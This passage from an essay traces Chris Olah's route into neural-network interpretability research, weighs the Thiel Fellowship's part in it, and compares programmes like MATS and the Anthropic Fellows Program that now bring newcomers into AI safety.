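The strengths can't be negative. The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They work out what each one means afterwards, mainly by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. The following year the team extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set that feature to a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge.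 The method was wasteful at this scale, because about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

### Tracing a model's steps

In March 2025, the team returned to studying circuits, this time in a language model, with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute that was easier to interpret and had 30 million features, then traced which features influenced which others on individual prompts.

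One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step, although the model could have memorized the answer as a single fact. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This swap is stronger evidence than the diagram, because the diagram describes a stand-in model, which can reach the right answer by a different route from the original.

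The researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in the paper were successes. Even in those examples, they saw only part of the computation. For instance, the method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could also take a person hours. Although the model was vastly larger than InceptionV1, this is still a long way from being able to check a whole model for dangerous behaviour.

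Later in 2025, the team studied how a Claude model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters it has used. The researchers found that this count lies along a curve in the space of activations. They could describe a position on the curve either by which features were active or by how far the activations had moved along it. The second description resembles the approach of Olah's 2014 topology essay. In a later comment on that essay, Olah wrote that he had had much more success with circuits and with features as directions, but the line-breaking work suggests that geometry is still useful alongside them.

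### Speaking at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026, Olah spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", a role that Nielsen, his mentor in Toronto, had already taken on.

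## Paying people without degrees to do interpretability

The Thiel Foundation chose Olah because of a 3D-printing project and kept paying him after he dropped it, so in practice it funded him rather than a particular subject. It did not set out to fund interpretability, and the award was not a grant for AI safety.

The foundation did support AI safety directly, through gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in gifts from the foundation, about as much as sixteen fellowships like Olah's. MIRI lists the foundation under "past contributors", its heading for donors who have given less than $500 in the past five years.

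One of the foundation's fellows, Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin, has given MIRI more than three times as much. His total of $5.4 million includes any matching funds his gifts attracted. The fellowship probably deserves little credit for his fortune or his interest in AI.

### Would Olah have got there without it?

In the spring of 2012, Olah's obvious alternative to the fellowship was to go back to the University of Toronto. He had taken his second year off, so a four-year degree would have kept him there until about the spring of 2015. Krizhevsky's group was there, which made it a good place to discover neural networks. Olah also already knew Nielsen, and could have joined his online study group in the evenings while he was a student. He would probably have come across neural networks even without the fellowship.

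The fellowship gave Olah time to work under Nielsen's supervision without having to fit it around an undergraduate's courses and exams. He probably reached Google in 2014 and worked on the DeepDream pictures published in June 2015, about when he would otherwise have been graduating.

Those years mattered because hardly anyone was doing this work. Describing the period to 80,000 Hours, Olah named only two other people who had looked inside networks, Mordvintsev and Matthew Zeiler, and Zeiler had done a little and then more or less stopped. Getting one more person into such a small field a few years early may have been quite valuable. The field was also easier to enter then than it would have been later.

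The effect may have been smaller. Olah was already writing ImplicitCAD unpaid when he applied. He had also spent a year defying the adults around him over the Sonne trial, so he might well have stayed out of university without their approval.

The importance of the money is harder to dismiss, even though Olah ranks it below the endorsement. He says people who leave university to work on their own projects need to be "in a privileged enough position" to support themselves. The stipend put him in that position. Without it he would have needed family help or a job, and a job would have taken much of the time he needed for those projects.

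Most likely, the grant brought Olah into research a few years sooner, and he would have ended up in or near the field anyway. This is a guess, and it depends on another guess about how he would have taken to a second year of lectures.

### The rest of the class of 2012

A funder who judges the Thiel Fellowship's selection method only by Olah will overrate it, because people write about the fellows who became famous. Comparing him with the other 2012 fellows partly corrects for this.

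Judging by the foundation's June 2012 announcement, Omar Rizwan was the fellow most likely to become an AI researcher, because his project was about artificial intelligence. According to the schedule hosted by ProPublica, he received $37,500 in 2014, equal to nine months' stipend, then forfeited the rest of his grant that year.

The foundation dated Rizwan's grant 1 December 2013, which suggests he started late. Dates in the schedule are unreliable, but this one fits the payments. He received nine months' worth in 2014, whereas a fellow paid monthly from July 2012 would have received the last payment that June. If Rizwan's stipend began in December 2013, he drew about $42,000 and gave up about $58,000. The foundation didn't record why he left, and people leave such programmes for good opportunities as well as bad experiences. Still, a stated interest in AI was a poor guide to which member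 of this class would do well-known AI research.

At least two fellows from the first two classes, Olah and almost certainly Nick Cammarata, went on to do interpretability. Those classes had 44 places, each worth up to $100,000. If the fellowship's only purpose had been to produce interpretability researchers, it would have cost up to $2.2 million for each one.

That calculation gives some reason to doubt that backing talented teenagers in general is a good way to find more interpretability researchers. It is not a fair judgment of the foundation, which wanted founders and inventors and got some, or of the fellows, since almost nobody in 2012 could have planned a career in interpretability.

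### What Olah tells people who want to copy him

The question Olah gets most often by email may be whether to go to university. He has written an essay about it on his website, and in 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that "for almost everyone who emails me, they should go to university".

Olah's reason is that working alone takes a lot of self-discipline. A university sets deadlines and exams, and a person with two free years has to work hard without them. He thinks many people can't do this, and that leaving university goes badly for them.

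Olah suggested that people who have already carried out a large project purely because they wanted to are likely to do well in something like the Thiel Fellowship or a year off. Many of the fellows he saw thrive had done significant personal projects in software or science. When Wiblin asked whether the path was just for the exceptionally talented, Olah guessed that self-motivation mattered most, though he didn't feel qualified to speak for people very different from himself.

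Olah would have passed his own test, and a funder could have seen that because the code for ImplicitCAD was public before the fellowship's deadline. A drawback of the test is that it selects people who were already working without support. They are the least likely to need a grant to do the work at all, though they may need one to do it full time.

Some of the other fellows who thrived had finished an undergraduate degree before they were 20, which would make them ineligible today. According to the Thiel Fellowship's *FAQ*, applicants must be 22 or younger and must not have a degree, and students must drop out if they win.

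Olah names two drawbacks of skipping university. One is immigration, a problem he calls underrated. The other is that young people find it much harder to form friendships and relationships outside university. He says this was "a really significant cost" that he didn't understand at the time.

He also says the advice doesn't apply to every field. In his experience, machine-learning institutions mostly care about results. But nobody can practise law without credentials, and he would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree.

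Olah's most practical suggestion for people who do try to enter research without a degree is to choose a slightly less famous researcher, read their work properly and email them specific questions about it. He says 99 per cent of the cold emails he receives are terrible, and even a polite request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning is unlikely to get a reply. An email with specific questions can easily be the best one the researcher gets that week.

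### How people enter the field now

Newcomers can now apply to programmes designed for them. MATS, a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London, places people with working AI safety researchers for ten to twelve weeks. The Anthropic Fellows Program does something similar at the company Olah co-founded. Anthropic initially planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. One group of fellows released an open-source version of the method that Olah's team uses to trace a model's steps.

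The Thiel Fellowship has meanwhile raised its grant to $250,000. The table uses the terms each programme advertised in 2026, with Olah's for comparison.

| Programme | Money | Length | Degrees | Mentoring | Choice of subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel Fellowship, 2012 | $100,000 | 2 years | Fellows had to leave university | A network of contacts, but fellows found their own mentors | Free |
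| Thiel Fellowship, 2026 | $250,000 | 2 years | Only people without a degree may apply | A network of founders, investors and scientists | Free |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month, with housing and meals, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more | All backgrounds accepted | At least an hour a week with a mentor | Depends on the mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows | A stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | 4 months | No PhD needed | Close supervision by Anthropic researchers | Fellows choose among mentors' proposals |

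The newer programmes are shorter, but their pay isn't low. MATS says that more than 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension get one, which pays $7,680 a month. A fellow who did the twelve weeks and a one-year extension would receive about $110,000 in under fifteen months, more than Olah got in two years. MATS also helps with J-1 visas, whereas Olah had no US visa during his fellowship.

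Some fellows have much more say in their projects than others. In MATS's Autumn 2026 programme, one biosecurity mentor offered "wide latitude" to define a project, while another group said it would assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, chose each project in discussion with the fellow. Anthropic's mentors pitched ideas at the start, gave fellows about a week to try some out, and then assigned projects.

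None of these arrangements would have suited Olah in 2012. He needed about a year to give up on 3D printing and find something better, and a four-month fellowship on somebody else's question would not have allowed that. A newcomer in 2026 has less need for such a year because interpretability is now an established subject that people can read about and apply to work on.

Olah might also have struggled to get in. MATS welcomes technical people with no machine-learning experience, but the scoring it used in summer 2026 put them at a disadvantage. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, gives the formula for applicants to the experimental track:

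score = 0.50 × m × (research skills) + 0.35 × (technical execution) + 0.15 × (soft skills)

The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Half of the technical mark is for machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent for other software engineering and 20 per cent for mathematics.

An applicant whose research was on 3D-printing software, and who got full marks for everything except machine learning, where they got none, would score 62.5 out of 100: 30 for research skills (0.50 × 0.60 × 100), 17.5 for technical execution (0.35 × 50) and 15 for soft skills. An applicant with directly relevant research would get the same total by scoring 62.5 on every item. About 600 of the programme's roughly 2,200 applicants got through this stage.

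This is sensible if the aim is to staff a twelve-week project with someone who can start at once. But such programmes then mostly support people who have already found the field, and somebody else has to fund the time they spend finding it. Olah would have been a strong applicant by the spring of 2014, when he had published his topology essay, but the Thiel Fellowship had funded the two years before that.

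In 2024, MATS surveyed former fellows from its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Seventy-two per cent said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. Thirty per cent said they would have come without a stipend. The respondents had finished the programme and chosen to answer, so they probably liked it more than most. People who couldn't afford to come unpaid may also have been less likely to apply.

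Some of them described an effect like the third-party validation that Olah valued. When asked how MATS had helped them in job applications, 38 per cent said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning experience that an employer can easily recognize. 49 per cent said it had improved their skills.

Their emphasis on mentors fits Olah's account of how people learn research. He divides it into technique, which he thinks people learn best by programming alongside someone good, and taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems. Taste is slow to learn because a researcher may have to finish a whole project to discover that it was a bad idea. He suggests listing possible problems and having a mentor rate each from one to ten, which gives a rough answer in minutes. The Thiel Foundation didn't provide a mentor who could do this for neural networks, but Olah was lucky enough to know one.

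### How many entrants have no degree?

No published figure gives the share of interpretability researchers without a degree, and the nearest numbers suggest that it is very small. In a large survey of AI researchers of all kinds, 71 per cent had PhDs, according to Tech Brew (2025). This was probably the survey of more than 4,000 people behind O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

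Almost all the former MATS fellows who replied in 2024 had a degree. The highest was a bachelor's for 40 per cent, a master's for 40 per cent and a PhD for 20 per cent. MATS reported that 48 per cent of fellows in its winter 2023–24 round were still studying for a degree.

In the analysis of MATS applications, the "no college" category made up 2 per cent of applicants in each of four successive rounds, or roughly 100 people out of 4,812, but there is no count of how many got in. The category's share of applicants for the summer 2026 round is listed as zero, which is probably an error or a gap in the data, because the four education levels for that round add up to only 75 per cent.

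Programmes can drop their degree requirements and still take almost nobody without a degree, because few such people apply and those who do compete with doctoral students who have had years of practice. Olah said in 2021 that he wasn't the only researcher at a leading lab without credentials, but the one colleague he named was Alec Radford, who he said had no PhD and might or might not have an undergraduate degree.

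### The case for paying universities instead

A funder could reasonably conclude from this that the money should go to universities. A doctoral student gets a supervisor, colleagues, a salary and several years to change direction. Olah pieced most of that together from a foundation, a friend writing a textbook and a long internship. A student who is bad at research, or bored by it, also leaves with a qualification that other employers understand. Bengio was offering Olah much the same things when he accepted him as a PhD student.

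Olah advises people choosing between a PhD and an industry lab to compare the particular groups they could join, rather than academia and industry in general, and to ask how much they would learn from the people in each group. He says the PhD quite often offers more mentoring and a research environment better suited to the person's tastes.

Doctoral funding is less useful to a 19-year-old without a first degree, since Bengio was unusual in being willing to overlook the lack of one. Someone who started a bachelor's degree in 2026 and went on to a PhD also might not finish until the mid-2030s, and many people in AI safety doubt that they have that long.

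The supply of supervisors limits every option. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI safety organizations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, and that automation was raising the standard newcomers had to meet. If that is right, more stipends for beginners, with or without degrees, will produce fewer researchers than a funder might hope, and the next $100,000 might be better spent freeing some of an experienced researcher's time to teach. Nielsen's months with Olah are an example of what such teaching can achieve.

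Anthropic already has many such researchers, and more than 35 per cent of its past fellows have joined it full time. This is efficient for the company, but it gives one AI developer a lot of influence over what newcomers study and where they later work. Outside donors could pay for supervision elsewhere.

Olah may soon be one of the larger donors. In January 2026, Dario Amodei made public that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Olah could choose to give some of his to 19-year-olds with unusual projects.
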